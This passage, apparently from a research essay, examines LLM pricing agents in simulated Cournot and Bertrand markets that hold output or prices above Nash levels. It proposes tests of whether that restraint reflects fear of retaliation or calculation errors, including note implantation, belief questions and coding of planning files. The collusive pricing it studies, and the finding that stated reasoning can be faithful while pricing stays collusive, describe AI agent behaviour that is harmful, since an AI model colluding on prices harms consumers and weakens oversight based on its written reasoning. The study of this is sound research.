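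Unaltered agents rarely wrote such warnings. The 42 runs produced 25,200 plans, so at most about 1 in 100 contained one of the 221 sentences. If each warning raised the next price by 0.039, together they would have raised the average price by less than 0.001, while actual prices averaged at least 0.2 above the Nash price. Warnings could have had lasting effects that a one-period comparison misses. Agents could also have been wary of price wars without writing it down, but then the text would not be evidence of their wariness.

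The implants were tested in periods 2 to 13, when agents had seen little of the market and were still trying out prices. The implants may have less influence on an agent with 100 periods of data, and the later prices are the ones that need explaining.

A more direct test would remove text instead of adding it. The experimenter would take the plans that contain a warning, delete only the sentence with the warning, and see whether the next price falls. This would show whether the warnings agents wrote themselves affected their prices.

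Agents can also write more about price wars without setting higher prices. When Fish and colleagues told agents to prefer earlier profit, the agents' plans became 1.8 times as likely to express concern about price wars, but prices hardly changed.

### When models write one thing and do another

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a *knowing-doing gap*, in which a model writes a correct algorithm for a problem and then fails to carry it out. A GPT-4 agent could likewise write down the right demand curve, note that 142 units is the best response to 90, and still choose 90. The correct calculation would not establish that the restraint was deliberate, because the agent could just as well have failed to act on what it had worked out.

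The gap disappears when an external program runs the model's algorithm. An experimenter could therefore let the agent write a short program and see the program's result before choosing an output. If output then rose from 90 to about 142, the agent had probably been failing to calculate or to apply its calculations. If output stayed at 90, that explanation would be much less likely, but habit and fear of retaliation would still be possible explanations.

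*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) finds a similar gap in games where players must infer what they cannot observe. It compares models' actions with their beliefs, both as stated in words and as read from their internal activity. Models frequently failed to choose the best action given their own beliefs, partly because they favoured certain answer letters, whatever those letters stood for. Stating the beliefs in the prompt did not consistently improve their play.

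This can be consistent with the implantation results, where a single sentence changed behaviour. The implanted sentences told the agent what to do, whereas an agent given only a belief has to work that out for itself. A model could follow its own advice well without being good at drawing conclusions from its beliefs. Evidence that notes influence prices is therefore not evidence that agents reason from expected retaliation to restraint.

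An agent whose written reasoning is honest may still price collusively. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) found across nine models that collusive pricing and faithful stated reasoning vary independently.

### Asking agents what they expect

An experimenter can also question agents directly. Fish and colleagues asked new agents, 20 times under each prompt, whether pricing below a competitor typically leads to more sales. The agents always said yes, so ignorance of this basic fact cannot explain why the first prompt led to higher prices. However, the question was easy. Fish and colleagues did not ask agents to describe their strategies, because Manning, Zhu and Horton had found language models unreliable at this.

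Questions with numerical answers are easier to check. In the Cournot market, with both firms making 90 units, the experimenter could ask:

- If the other firm makes 90 units and you make 142, what will your profit be?
- If you make 142 units now, how many will the other firm make next period?

The correct answer to the first question is 97.6, and a forced deviation reveals the answer to the second. An agent that answers roughly 97.6 to the first and 150 to the second has the beliefs that genuine collusion requires, and its belief about B's response is correct if B does respond that way. An agent that answers 80 to the first has misread demand. The two questions would also clarify what an agent means by "higher output means lower profit".

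Asking an agent about retaliation could make it start taking that risk into account, so the experimenter should ask the question in a copy of the run and then discard the copy.

### Coding the planning files

Deshpande and Jacobson had their agents keep PLANS and INSIGHTS files but report no systematic analysis of them. The nine two-firm runs alone would have produced 5,400 versions of each file. The paper links to public code and data for all experiments, so if the data include these files, analysing them would require no new runs.

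Two people could code each version for four things:

- **Demand:** whether the agent thinks its profit would rise or fall if it made more and its rival's output stayed the same.
- **Rival:** what it expects the other firm to produce.
- **Retaliation:** whether it expects the other firm to respond if it expands, and whether it gives this as a reason for holding back.
- **Search:** whether it plans to test other outputs or to stop.

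The coders should not know what kind of opponent the agent faced or what the agent produced next. They should also ignore any output the agent announces, because "stay at 90 units" predicts the next output very well but gives no reason for it. They need a category for unclear entries. A mere mention of competitors means little because the prompt tells agents to consider demand, costs and competitors, and the absence of a stated belief means little because the prompt also tells them to be brief.

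The next step is to test whether the beliefs predict the agent's output in the following period:

next output = baseline + a × own output + b × rival's output + c × retaliation + d × demand error + e × search stopped

Each firm has its own baseline in each run. Each of the last three variables is 1 if the notes contain the relevant belief or decision and 0 otherwise. A clearly negative c would mean that agents produced less after writing that they expected retaliation than their recent output alone would predict. A negative d or e would point towards error. If c, d and e were all close to zero, the notes would be poor evidence for either explanation.

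Agents copy old notes forward, so 5,400 versions contain far less information than 5,400 independent observations. A sensible precaution is to estimate the equation on eight runs, predict the ninth, and repeat this with each run left out in turn. If the codes do not improve the predictions, they probably do not capture anything that holds across runs.

GPT-4's notes from the control runs, where it reached the Nash output, would be a useful comparison. If it wrote about retaliation just as often in those runs, such remarks are probably boilerplate. The timing of the remarks also matters. If an agent first mentions a fear of retaliation 50 periods after its output fell to 90, that fear probably did not cause the fall, though it may have helped keep output low.

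Even a belief that predicts output well need not cause it, so the last step would be to write a belief into the agent's notes, without any advice, and see whether output changes. The experimenter would copy a run in which both firms make 90 units. In some copies, the added note would state that if the agent makes more, its rival will make 95 units for one period. In others, the figure would be 150. Expanding to 142 units gains the agent 7.6 at once. If the rival then makes 95 units and the agent returns to 90, the agent loses about 4, so expanding is still profitable. If the rival makes 150, the agent loses at least 30.

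An agent that weighs these consequences should expand in the first case and, unless it is very impatient, hold back in the second. An agent that stays at 90 in both may be reacting just to the mention of a response, or may be ignoring its notes. A third set of copies, told in their notes that the rival will stay at 90 whatever happens, would help distinguish these two explanations.
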